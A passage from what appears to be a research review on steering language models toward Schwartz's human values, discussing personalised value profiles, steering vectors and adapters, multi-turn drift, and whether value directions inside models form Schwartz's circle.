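Selection improved the last measure in all six models, but coverage hardly changed and fell in two. The selected values also came from a larger pool, so the comparison changes two things at once. Comparing the six selected values with six random ones from the same pool would isolate the effect of selection.

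### Testing the rule on survey profiles

Poole and Jahanbakhsh took value profiles from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who had completed the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. For each of the nineteen values, they chose eight people who ranked it highest and whose profiles differed as much as possible. These 152 profiles cover the circle well, but rare ones, such as those with power at the top, are far more common among them than in the population.

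The questions came from 1,501 first-person dilemmas that language models had written around 132 pairs of values. Three models, one of which had helped write the dilemmas, checked that both sides were defensible. The two values in each pair belong to different higher-order groups, but they can still be neighbours on the circle, as universalism–tolerance and self-direction–thought are. Each group has two neighbours and one opposite, so probably only about a third of the pairs come from opposite groups. The dilemmas therefore test how a model handles a broader range of competing considerations than the conflicts Schwartz's theory describes.

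Such dilemmas make up a small part of chatbot use. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from real conversations, a classifier found 92 that asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved central values from different groups. The count leaves out conflicts that appear later in a conversation or in other kinds of tasks.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared prompts, steering vectors and LoRA adapters trained with DPO. They built one vector and one adapter for each value, then combined the vectors or adapters for the two values relevant to a question. Nineteen adapters can therefore cover any profile, without a new training run for each user. This method assumes that the effects of two adapters add up, which may not hold when their values conflict.

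All the prompts told the model to recommend one option clearly. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are reversed.

In the example above, the user ranks the three relevant values in the order caring, self-direction, security. An answer that expresses them in that order scores 1. An answer that puts self-direction ahead of caring scores 0.5, even though the selection rule produces that order. The rule accounts for how relevant each value is and the correlation does not, so a model that followed the rule perfectly could still score below 1.

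The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and 132 dilemmas held back from training. GPT-4o also rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well each answer's reasoning supported its recommendation. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen3 8B and the prompt conditions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Method | Llama: correlation | Llama: logic | Qwen: correlation | Qwen: logic | Gemini: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
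| No steering | .13 | 4.00 | .10 | 4.07 | .06 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity in the prompt | .13 | 3.95 | .08 | 4.01 | .07 |
| Whole value profile in the prompt | .29 | 3.64 | .40 | 2.90 | .21 |
| Selected values in the prompt | .37 | 3.81 | .54 | 3.49 | .35 |
| Steering vectors only | .34 | 3.46 | .34 | 3.24 | not tested |
| Adapters only | .38 | 3.70 | .25 | 3.98 | not tested |
| Selected values and steering vectors | .48 | 3.16 | .54 | 2.74 | not tested |
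| Selected values and adapters | .52 | 3.41 | .59 | 3.30 | not tested |

In all three models, selecting values worked better than giving the model the whole profile. Combining adapters with the prompt gave the closest match in both models where Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried it. Steering vectors helped Llama, but in Qwen they left the correlation almost unchanged and lowered the logic score by 0.74. The researchers had not tuned the vectors as carefully for Qwen, so its result may understate how well vectors can work.

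The advantage of selection seems to depend on naming the lower priorities as well as the targets. When the researchers removed the lower priorities from Llama's prompt, the correlation fell from .36 to .30 on a smaller set of answers. That is about the same as with the whole profile, so naming two relevant values was probably not enough without also naming the relevant values to put second.

Demographic details had almost no effect, which suggests that they gave the models little usable information about an individual's values. For groups, Kim and colleagues built value profiles of 22 American demographic groups from 5% of a set of opinion data, then had models predict each group's most common answers. Compared with just naming the group, a profile of Schwartz values raised average accuracy slightly, from 56.5% to 58.6% in Qwen3-32B, from 53.2% to 57.8% in Phi-4 and from 57.5% to 58.2% in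 GLM-4. But Phi-4's accuracy for income groups fell from 55.1% to 52.8%.

### How one user's advice changed

In one dilemma from Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, the writer must decide whether to take a six-month funded residency to document street vendors. The residency offers complete independence, but three older neighbours rely on the writer for medication deliveries, and a sister with newborn twins needs help in the evenings. The user cares most about achievement, self-direction and control over resources, so the rule selected achievement and self-direction.

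Without steering, or with only demographic details, Llama recommended staying at home. It recommended the residency under every method that used the value profile. With adapters and selected values, it suggested delegating the existing commitments and argued that a stronger career would let the user do more good later.

Personalisation therefore changed the recommendation as well as the wording. The study did not measure whether people found the advice useful, and someone who already puts achievement first may benefit more from a reminder about the neighbours. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice matched to a person's values is probably more persuasive, so a company or campaign could use the same profile to manipulate that person.

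### Which profiles were hardest to match

The table shows Llama's correlations for users with different top values. The last column is the gain from no steering to selected values with adapters.

| User's top value | No steering | Whole profile | Selected values | Selected values and adapters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power–dominance | −.04 | .04 | .23 | .41 | .45 |
| Power–resources | −.04 | .17 | .26 | .48 | .52 |
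| Achievement | .11 | .24 | .29 | .43 | .32 |
| Security–personal | .04 | .17 | .26 | .42 | .38 |
| Tradition | .19 | .37 | .47 | .59 | .40 |
| Universalism–concern | .23 | .35 | .43 | .54 | .31 |
| Universalism–nature | .24 | .42 | .47 | .61 | .37 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values are the hardest to steer towards because they run against the model's helpful and cautious defaults. Users who prioritize these values do have some of the lowest final correlations. But steering improved the correlations more for the two power values than for either universalism value. Users who prioritize power ended up with a poorer match mostly because the model started further from their priorities. The researchers' explanation fits achievement better, since its gain was also small.

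Personal security also ended up with a low correlation, although it is a conservation value. The contrast may therefore be between values that concern a person's own interests and those that concern other people, which is another way Schwartz divides the circle. Each row covers only eight people, so small differences between values mean little.

Logic scores were lower for these users too. When both targets were personal values, Llama averaged 2.78 with vectors and selected values. The judge may have marked answers down for what they recommended, despite an instruction not to. Even with the prompt alone, answers for personal values scored 3.68, compared with 3.86 for social values.

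### What human readers noticed

Language models had written the training examples, selected the target values and scored the results, so an adapter could have learned to express values in ways that other models detect but people do not. Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked the scores against human ratings in two studies.

In the first, 52 people rated the logic of answers on the judge's five-point scale. Their average was 4.10 for answers without steering, 4.04 for the prompt with selected values and 3.88 for the version with adapters. The judge, GPT-4o, gave the same sample 3.97, 3.88 and 3.41. The decline with adapters was therefore less than half as large in the human ratings. The human raters also agreed poorly with one another, so it is uncertain how much steering weakens reasoning.

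In the second study, 51 people rated how strongly 510 answers expressed particular values, from 1 to 6:

| Values rated | No steering | Selected values in the prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two targets | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The target values rose by a statistically significant but small amount, about 4% of the scale. With the same prompt, Llama's rank correlation rose from .13 to .37. These results are compatible because a small change can reorder values that an answer expresses almost equally. A reader who compared the two answers might still notice little difference in the values they express.

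People did not rate value expression in the adapters' answers, so the highest correlations in the main test, .52 and .59, rest on GPT-4o-mini's ratings alone. In the conditions that people did rate, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with theirs at .48.

The other values stayed level on average, but this does not rule out spillover. The averages combine values next to the targets on the circle with values opposite them, so a rise in one group could cancel a fall in the other.

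### When the user pulls the other way

A single answer to a balanced dilemma gives the user no chance to respond. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied ten-turn conversations in which the model's assigned value could match or conflict with the user's. A conflict could arise in practice if a company assigns values to its chatbot, or if a user's stored profile differs from what she wants today.

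The conversations covered two opposed pairs, self-direction against security and universalism against power, with five scenarios each. Gemma 4 31B played the user. The researchers steered the assistants, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with either a prompt or a steering vector. Each method also had an adaptive version. The adaptive prompt added reminders when a judge model detected drift, and the adaptive vector became stronger when the model moved away from its target.

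To track the values, the researchers trained a linear probe on the models' activations and subtracted its score for one value in each pair from its score for the other. Without any instruction, all three models leaned towards self-direction rather than security, and universalism rather than power. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow.

When the user and the assistant's instructions promoted opposing values, the value the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether the user or the assistant promoted it. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias determines which side prevails. A simpler description is that the two influences roughly cancelled out, leaving the model near its original preferences.

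The count also depends on the probe's zero point, which the researchers set using average scores in its training texts. A score just above zero therefore does not necessarily mean a reader would see a preference. The probe also processes the whole conversation, including the user's messages, so its score may partly reflect what the user said.

When the user and the assistant promoted the same value, steering the assistant added little to the user's influence in Qwen and the smaller Llama. A personalised profile is supposed to match the user, so steering towards it may change little if her messages already make her priorities clear. Steering could help more in the first few answers, or when she describes a problem neutrally, as in the dilemmas that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used.

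The effect of steering often weakened as the conversation went on. When the prompt promoted self-direction and the user favoured security, Qwen's score fell from 2.10 on the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 on later turns. The larger Llama declined from 1.13 to 0.40, while the smaller one stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Even when the user and assistant both promoted power, the smaller Llama moved towards power for a few turns but, under the ordinary prompt, was back on the universalism side by turn 7. People who value power may therefore get a poor match in a long conversation even if the first answer suits them.

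Steering vectors drifted back less, but in some directions they ruined the text. A judge model rated the coherence of each answer out of 100. These are the averages for the ordinary steering vector when the user promoted the same value:

| Steered towards | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 87.7 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Security | 25.0 | 28.5 | 79.3 |
| Universalism | 86.0 | 24.5 | 68.1 |
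| Power | 61.1 | 84.8 | 91.7 |

Without steering, the averages were about 84 for Qwen and 93 for both Llamas. The lowest scores came from answers that repeated themselves up to the length limit. Both Llamas became less coherent even when Liscio and colleagues steered them towards universalism, which the models already favoured, so pushing against a model's preferences can't be the only cause of the decline. The adaptive vector delayed the decline but did not prevent it. It also raised the smaller Llama's score for security from 28.5 to 74.1. Poole and Jahanbakhsh added two vectors at once but tested only single answers, so it is unknown whether their combinations would stay coherent over ten turns.

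## Whether value directions inside models form the circle

If a model represents values as Schwartz's theory describes, the steering vectors for neighbouring values should point in similar directions, and those for opposing values should point in roughly opposite directions. Adding the security vector would then also move the model's activations towards conformity and away from stimulation, which would give engineers a reason to expect the spillover that the circle predicts.

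*Steering Geometry*, by Mohammad Mahdi Abootorabi and colleagues, tests whether value directions inside models form the circle. The best vectors partly matched it, but the match is less certain than the statistics suggest. Clusters of similar values could also produce such a match without any opposition between values.

### Comparing twenty vectors with the theory

Abootorabi and colleagues first assembled 26,428 examples covering Schwartz's nineteen values and objectivity, the category Kiesel and colleagues added. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses a value, and an answer meant not to express it. About 97% come from the arguments in ValueEval, and the rest come from the questionnaires in ValueBench.

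For example, an argument that cities should ban cars because traffic endangers children would become the question "Should cities ban cars?", with the danger to children as the answer that expresses personal security. Gemma-4-26B, a Google model, would then write a second answer that does not express that value, such as an objection to the cost. The researchers checked 100 examples by hand and judged 89% of the generated answers valid. Most of the rest still expressed the value or differed too little from the original answer.

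The researchers used several steering methods to build vectors for each value from 200 examples per value. Because the methods work differently, the researchers defined every vector as the average change that the method makes to the model's activations. They then centered the vectors by subtracting the average of all twenty from each one, and measured the cosine similarity of every pair.

For the theoretical prediction, they spaced the twenty values evenly around the circle, 18 degrees apart:

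predicted similarity = cos(18° × steps between the values)

| Steps apart | Example | Angle | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stimulation and hedonism | 18° | .95 |
| 5 | Stimulation and face | 90° | 0 |
| 10 | Stimulation and conformity–interpersonal | 180° | −1 |

Twenty values make 190 pairs. For each steering method, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and measured similarities. A high correlation means that values closer together on the circle tend to have more similar vectors.

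### Results for seven steering methods

Four of the methods start from the difference in activations between the two kinds of answer. CAA subtracts the average activation for one kind from the average for the other, as Han and colleagues did. SAS first splits the activations into many separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to do this, and then makes a similar comparison. SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the CAA direction, and ODESteer moves them in a series of small steps.

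BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer instead search for a change, in any direction, that makes the model more likely to give the desired answer. The table also includes the model's raw activations for answers that express each value, without any steering method.

| Method | Starts from | Qwen3.5-9B base | Qwen3.5-9B instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations | .51 | .33 | .42 |
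| CAA | Activations | .46 | .24 | .50 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | .40 | .20 | .49 |
| ODESteer | Activations | .27 | .21 | .31 |
| Raw activations | No steering | .22 | .13 | .24 |
| BiPO | Output | .12 | −.01 | .11 |
| OPT | Output | .11 | .06 | −.05 |
| COLD-Steer | Output | .03 | −.06 | −.04 |

The methods that start from activations all matched the circle better than the raw activations did, and those that start from the output all matched it worse. But even for SAS on the Qwen base model, the predictions account for only about a quarter of the variation in similarity. SphericalSteer depends on the CAA direction, so its results are not independent confirmation.

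Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the output-based methods find shortcuts, since many directions can make a model choose a particular answer and most of them may have little to do with how the model represents the value. The methods that matched the circle better also had more predictable effects on the model's accuracy for other values.

The researchers' claim that the two kinds of method steer the target value about equally well is roughly true for Qwen but not for Llama. On Qwen, the output-based methods raised the share of value-aligned choices by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, and the others raised it by 9.4 to 11.7. On Llama, the output-based methods raised it by only 6.0 to 7.5 points, while CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer raised it by 17.6 to 19.9. Some of the output-based vectors may therefore be poor vectors rather than effective shortcuts. Training each one twice from different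 starting points would show whether the method finds a stable direction.

### Model size, family and instruction tuning

To compare models, the researchers used CAA on base models of different sizes:

| Family | Rank correlation with the circle, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | .25 (0.8 billion), .34 (2 billion), .41 (4 billion), .46 (9 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | .24 (7 billion), .31 (14 billion), .33 (32 billion) |
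| Gemma 3 | .13 (1 billion), .30 (4 billion), .41 (12 billion) |

The match with the circle improved with model size in all three families, and SphericalSteer showed the same trend in both Qwen families. For raw activations, the match stayed between .14 and .22 with no steady rise. Larger models therefore seem to separate the two kinds of answer in a way that fits the circle better, even though their activations as a whole do not.

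Newer families also tended to score higher than older ones of similar size. Falcon-7B scored .20, Mistral-7B .32 and Qwen3.5-9B .46. General ability does not fully explain these differences, because Gemma-4-31B scored .38, slightly below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

Small differences between families mean little, however. The paper reports .37 for CAA on the Llama 3.1 8B base model in the comparison of families but .50 in the comparison of methods, and does not explain the difference. That gap is as large as many of the gaps between families.

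Instruction tuning weakened the match for every method in the earlier table. It fell from .51 to .33 for SAS and halved for CAA. This matters because people mostly use instruction-tuned models. But the researchers compared the two versions of only one model, so the drop may be larger or smaller in others.

### Negative similarities

Some pairs of value vectors had negative similarities. This alone does not show that the values conflict, because centering produces negative similarities even when there is no conflict.

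Suppose three values have the vectors (10, 1, 0, 0), (10, 0, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 1). They share a large first component and are otherwise unrelated, and each pair has a similarity of .99. Centering subtracts their average, (10, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), from each vector, so the first becomes (0, ⅔, −⅓, −⅓). Every pair then has a similarity of −.5, although none of the values opposes another.

Centered vectors add up to zero, so they cannot all point the same way. If they have equal lengths, the average similarity between different vectors is −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of vectors. For twenty vectors, that is −1/19, or about −.05. A slightly negative similarity between tradition and stimulation is therefore not evidence that the two values are opposed.

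This shift does not create the correlations in the table. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the pairs by similarity, and lowering every similarity by the same amount does not change that order. The predicted similarities also average −1/19.

### A circle or four clusters

The correlation for SAS on the Qwen base model has a p-value below 10⁻¹³, but the test overstates how much independent evidence there is. The appendix confirms that it is a standard test on 190 observations. These are the similarities between pairs of only twenty vectors, and each vector appears in nineteen pairs. If the security vector is unusual, for example, nineteen similarities change together.

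A permutation test would avoid this problem. It randomly reassigns the twenty value names to the vectors, recalculates the correlation and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that match the circle at least as well as the correct names do. Abootorabi and colleagues report no permutation test. A correlation of .51 would probably pass one, because shuffled names should rarely produce a correlation that high, but the weaker results are less certain to pass.

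Passing the test would still not show that the vectors form a circle. They could instead fall into four clusters, one for each higher-order group, with all pairs within a cluster equally similar and all other pairs equally dissimilar. These clusters would have no circular order and no opposites, so openness to change would be no further from conservation than from self-enhancement. Yet if hedonism counts as openness, face as self-enhancement and humility as conservation, the vectors would have a rank correlation of .61 with the theoretical circle, which is higher than any method achieved.

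Vectors with even less structure can get a moderate score. If they only grouped values with the same name, such as the two power values or the four universalism values, and all other pairs were equally similar, they would score .35. Several models in the study scored below .35.

The paper has two other measures, but neither is enough to tell whether the value directions form a circle. The first is the difference in average similarity between pairs from the same family of values and pairs from opposing groups. It was .40 for SAS on the Qwen base model, but four clusters would also produce a large difference. The second ranks pairs from closely related to opposing, and its correlation for SAS was .39. It distinguishes opposing groups from unrelated ones, but combines that difference with the clustering of similar values. A clearer test would compare pairs from opposite groups with pairs from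 groups at right angles, as Maio and colleagues could do with their students' rankings.

### Rewording and overlapping labels

Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a new sample of examples, with every question and answer reworded, and with a sample that favoured arguments that had only one value label.

| Model and method | Original | New sample | Reworded | More single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
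| Qwen3.5-9B, SAS | .51 | .45 | .44 | .31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, CAA | .46 | .44 | .46 | .32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, raw activations | .22 | .21 | .24 | .12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAS | .42 | .45 | .39 | .34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAA | .50 | .53 | .49 | .43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw activations | .24 | .24 | .23 | .13 |

The output-based methods stayed between −.09 and .12 throughout, so the difference between the two kinds of method is robust. The ranking within each kind is less robust. SAS beat CAA on the original Qwen examples but not on the reworded ones, and rewording raised ODESteer from .27 to .43.

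The new sample cannot be exactly as described. The researchers report 200 new examples for every value, with no overlap with the earlier sample, but the dataset contains only 296 examples in total for hedonism and 336 for interpersonal conformity. This affects only two of the twenty values, so it probably changed the result little.

A more serious concern is that the vectors could partly represent the difference between human and machine writing. In the original data, people had written most of the answers that express a value, while a model had written most of the others. When a single model reworded all the answers, the match to the circle hardly changed.

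The arguments used for different values still overlap after rewording. The 25,517 examples from ValueEval come from 9,324 arguments, so the average argument appears under almost three values. An argument about protecting the poor might appear under both universalism and benevolence, and sharing such arguments would make the two values' vectors similar regardless of how the model represents them.

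Overlap between the arguments for two values can make their vectors look much more similar than they should. Suppose a model represents values A and B at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero, but 40% of the arguments for each value also express the other. The vectors built from those arguments are then roughly A + 0.4B and B + 0.4A. If A and B have equal lengths, the cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.8 / 1.16, or about 0.69. Mittal and colleagues found a similar problem with organisational values.

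The correlation for SAS on Qwen fell from .51 to .31 in the sample with more single-label arguments, which tests the effect of overlapping labels. Abootorabi and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the change in sample, because the correlation for raw activations fell too. But the raw activations are averaged over the same arguments, so overlapping labels would also have raised their original correlation. About half of the arguments in this sample still had several labels, so the correlation might fall further with no overlap.

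### A test with moral foundations

The researchers also tried a different theory, in case the results depended on Schwartz's. Moral foundations theory describes morality in terms of care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The first two form an "individualizing" family, about the treatment of individuals, and the other four form a "binding" family, about holding groups together. The theory doesn't arrange them in a circle, so it predicts only that foundations in the same family should have more similar vectors.

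Using 200 examples per foundation from Reddit posts, the researchers measured how much more similar pairs in the same family were, on average, than pairs from different families. For the four methods that start from activations, the difference was between .04 and .10 in both models. For the output-based methods, it was between −.03 and .03.

This agrees with the main result but adds little statistical support. There are only fifteen ways to split six foundations into a family of two and a family of four. Even if the correct split fitted better than all the others, chance would produce that result one time in fifteen, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The prediction also does not cover opposites, so it cannot help distinguish a circle from clusters.

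### The ten-value map

Han and colleagues looked for the circle in the directions that their prompted and unprompted vectors share, using one direction for each of Schwartz's ten values in Qwen2.5-7B. They used principal component analysis to project these directions onto two dimensions, which accounted for 72.5% of the variation between them. For ten unrelated directions, the figure would be about 22%, so the value directions lie close to a plane.

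Points on a plane can still be in any order. To test the order, Han and colleagues rotated and rescaled the points to fit the theoretical circle as closely as possible, then measured the fit on a scale where 1 is perfect. They repeated this with random directions, and with the original directions with their value names shuffled.

| Model | Four groups | Four groups, random directions | Ten values | Ten values, random directions | Ten values, shuffled names |
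|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .71 | .56 | .29 | .23 | .17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .64 | .53 | .25 | .25 | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | .60 | .53 | .24 | .24 | .17 |

The four groups have a fit of .6 to .7, not much higher than the fit for random directions, which is more than .5. Four points can have only three orders around a circle, so a random arrangement has the correct order a third of the time. The uncertainty ranges for the real and random directions overlap in all three models.

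The test is harder with ten values, and only Qwen2.5-7B clearly beat random directions on it. Han and colleagues conclude that every model orders the ten values better than chance, because the correct names always fitted better than shuffled ones. That comparison is not enough to show that a model has learned the order, since random directions, which contain no information about values, also fitted better than the shuffled names.

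The same analysis did not produce a circle when applied to the directions in which prompted and unprompted vectors differ. If Qwen2.5-7B has a circular arrangement, it is in the part that the two kinds of vector share, which also seems to carry most of the value's meaning.

### Vectors that can replace each other

A good match to the circle would not guarantee that each vector controls its own value. Xu and Sun (2026) show why in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, where they built vectors for two rival theories of ethics, Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. Whether an act is right depends on the rule behind it under Kantian deontology, and on how much it adds to people's welfare under act utilitarianism.

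Xu and Sun made one steering vector for Kantian ethics and one for utilitarianism. For each theory, they recorded a model's activations when an instruction told it to apply that theory, and subtracted the activations under a neutral instruction. They then used the vectors to steer three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and had a judge model score every answer from 0 to 1 for both theories. They tested whether the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score more than the utilitarian vector does, whereas the usual check is only whether the Kantian vector raises it.

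The two vectors did not separate the two theories' scores by a useful margin. At the strengths used in the main experiment, their effects on either score differed by no more than a few hundredths of a point. At the higher strength, they produced word-for-word identical answers in up to a third of cases. Written instructions worked far better, each raising its own theory's score relative to the other's by between three quarters of a point and a full point.

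The Kantian and utilitarian vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Xu and Sun split them into a shared part, s, and a difference, d, so that the Kantian vector is s + d and the utilitarian one is s − d. The difference made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about .84 to .90. The shared part resembled the effect of telling the model to apply an ethical framework without saying which one.

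Centering would hide this completely. The average of the two vectors is s, and subtracting it leaves d and −d, which have a similarity of −1. On a centered map, the two theories would look like perfect opposites even though steering with either has almost the same effect. With twenty vectors, centering does not force this result, but the map still shows only the differences left after removing the shared part. Abootorabi and colleagues do not report how large those differences are.

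Value vectors can also have a substantial shared part. When Han and colleagues subtracted each unprompted vector from the prompted vector for the same value, the ten differences had an average similarity of .48 to one another. These differences mostly represented a tendency to follow instructions, as described earlier.

The result for ethical theories does not apply to every pair of opposites. Xu and Sun used the same procedure for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, and at twice the normal strength each vector moved the answers towards its own tone. Steering along d alone also partly separated the two ethical theories. At higher strengths, it achieved between a quarter and two fifths of the effect of written instructions, with an acceptable loss of quality.

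The main experiment used only eight situations, although another 24 gave the same result for one type of vector. Scores from a second judge model led to the same overall conclusions, but its Kantian scores agreed only weakly with those from the first.

The same test would be useful for Schwartz's values because the circle clearly predicts the result. The vectors for conformity and tradition, which are neighbours, should be partly interchangeable, unlike those for tradition and stimulation. If the vectors for tradition and stimulation were also interchangeable, the circle would fail as a guide to steering, even if the centered vectors fitted it well.

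### Whether text alone produces the circle

Models learn from text, so a circle formed by their value vectors might only reflect which ideas people often write about together. Coelho and colleagues raised a similar possibility for people, who can arrange values in a circle using only what the values mean.

The circle appears in ordinary language use. *Value Faces* (2026) scored the values people showed in different conversations. The average correlation between scores fell steadily from .26 for neighbouring values to −.17 for opposing values. Conversations that scored high on stimulation, for example, also tended to score high on hedonism and low on conformity. If the scoring sometimes confused neighbouring values, as judge models do, the .26 is too high.

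The meaning of short texts is enough to produce a rough circle. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) gave the 57 items of the PVQ-RR questionnaire to embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The study used no questionnaire answers and no steering. Because the items are all similar sentences, the raw embeddings showed almost no negative relationships. These appeared after the researchers subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings.

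For the best embedding model, Pellert and colleagues found that the similarities between the nineteen values correlated at .74 with the correlations from human surveys. This figure is not directly comparable with the .51 for steering vectors, because Abootorabi and colleagues used an idealised circle, which leaves out the uneven spacing between values in the human data. A fairer comparison would also test the steering vectors against the human data.

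Pellert and colleagues also drew a map of the values and aligned it with the human one. The similarity was .88 on the first dimension and .82 on the second. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) gives .85 as the usual minimum for calling a structure replicated, so only the first dimension passes. Neither dimension meets the stricter standard of .90 that Schwartz and Cieciuch set for their 49 groups. The questionnaire is also freely available online, so it may have been in the embedding models' training data.

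Embedding models have learned from huge amounts of text, so this doesn't show that simple word counts would be enough. The best evidence on word counts comes from a dictionary of more than 1,000 value words. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, its developers looked at how the words for different values related to each other in five collections of text, including blogs, fiction and Facebook posts. The four higher-order groups appeared clearly in all five, but the ten values were less orderly. Universalism often merged with the conservation values, and hedonism lay close to benevolence.

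Word use therefore gives roughly the same result that Han and colleagues found inside models, with the four groups easier to recognise than the order of the ten values. Vectors that reflected only word use could produce their map.

One result, however, suggests that values do not appear together in sentences in the pattern of the circle. If they did, a scoring rule based on which values appear together should make a classifier's wrong labels fit the circle better. In the tests by Yeste and Rosso described earlier, such a rule did no better than one based on a random order of the values. Only the rule based on the real circle helped.

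This evidence is weak for two reasons. First, the measure of fit uses distances on Schwartz's circle, which favours the rule built from the same distances. Second, only about 6% of the sentences express more than one value, so there was little overlap to learn from. Each argument used to make the steering vectors expresses far more values. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the project in which experts labelled the sentences, which come from news articles and party manifestos.

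None of these studies applies a text-only method to the examples that produced the steering vectors. Researchers could build a vector for each value from word counts alone, using the same 200 pairs of answers, and compare those vectors with the circle in the same way. The model would have to be adding the structure itself if the word-count vectors scored close to zero, but if they also scored about .5, the geometry of the steering vectors would not be evidence of anything about the model beyond the text it had just read.

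## Whether raising one value changes the others as the circle predicts

When researchers raise one value in a language model, nearby values on the circle usually rise more than distant ones. Whether the distant values actually fall is much less certain, because most studies report relative scores, in which some values have to go down whenever others go up.

### A weak and a strong prediction

The circle supports two predictions about how raising one value affects the others. The weak prediction is that the value's neighbours change more positively than its opposites. The strong prediction is that the neighbours rise and the opposites fall.

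The invented figures below show the difference. A researcher has raised security in two models and scored four values before and after.

| Value | Change in model A | Change in model B | Either model after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security (target) | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Conformity | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Achievement | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Stimulation | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Both models fit the weak prediction, but only model B fits the strong one, because stimulation rises slightly in model A. After centering, the two models look identical and stimulation seems to fall in both. Centered scores can therefore test only the weak prediction.

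Schwartz's theory is about relative priorities, so centered scores are enough to test whether a model's priorities shift as a person's would. Maio and colleagues tested for the same kind of shift in students by having them rank values. For a company that steers a chatbot towards security, the more practical worry is that the chatbot will stop suggesting anything adventurous. To find out whether it does, the company needs to compare uncentered scores from the steered and unsteered models.

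### Answers within one session

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested whether a model's answers within one session correlate the way people's do. They gave the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, with all the items in one prompt. Each model answered it 300 times under each of five prompts, at two temperatures.

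The basic prompt only asked for ratings. Three others each added one thing, either a name, demographic details or a short character sketch written by the model. The fifth, value anchoring, told the model to answer as a person with one concern, such as "obeying all rules and laws". These phrases came from another values questionnaire, and each described one value without mentioning the other eighteen.

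The researchers correlated the nineteen values across sessions, turned the correlations into a map and compared it with the human map from the 49-group study. The table shows how much the maps differed across models and temperatures, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Prompt | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Name | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Demographic details | 0.15 | 0.75 |
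| Character sketch | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Anchoring gave the closest match, or tied for it, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and temperature. In the remaining combination, Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details.

With the basic prompt, the models' answers hardly varied from one session to the next, which left little to correlate. The poor result therefore does not show that the models' values lack the circular structure. Anchoring provides the missing variation by creating a population of characters whose main concerns cover the whole circle. The resulting map supports the between-person claim, with characters in place of people.

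Rozen and colleagues also ran an analysis closer to a steering test. For each anchor, they compared the other values' scores with the anchored value's score, then averaged the results over all nineteen anchors. The scores fell with distance from the anchor, in a wave-like pattern, in every model except Gemma 2 9B. Every value appears at every distance, so the pattern can't arise just because models score some values higher than others. Word matching is also an unlikely cause, since the phrase about obeying rules shares little wording with the items for security or tradition.

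This is good evidence for the weak prediction, at least in questionnaire answers. It leaves the strong prediction open because the researchers measured the drop from the anchored value, not from the model's answers without an anchor. The basic prompt would be a poor baseline because, with it, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, which people rank 16th, and caring for close others 18th, which people rank first. Sessions with only a name in the prompt might be a better baseline.

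### Steering GPT-4o towards each value

Han and colleagues used their Value Portrait benchmark to score all ten values in GPT-4o after steering it towards each one. In the prompt, they told the model that it held a value, such as power, and defined that value. Steering towards power raised the power score by 0.55 points and the scores of its neighbours, achievement and security, by 0.49 and 0.47. Universalism fell by 1.10 and benevolence by 0.86.

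In their discussion, the researchers list eleven pairs of values that behaved as the theory predicts. We can't tell from those pairs alone how often the prediction failed, but the researchers also published the full table of 100 changes. The averages below come from that table. They exclude the target values and use the circular order given at the start.

| Steps from the target value | Average change | Number that rose |
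|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | +0.22 | 17 of 20 |
| 2 | +0.07 | 11 of 20 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 7 of 20 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 4 of 20 |
| 5 (opposites) | −0.18 | 2 of 10 |

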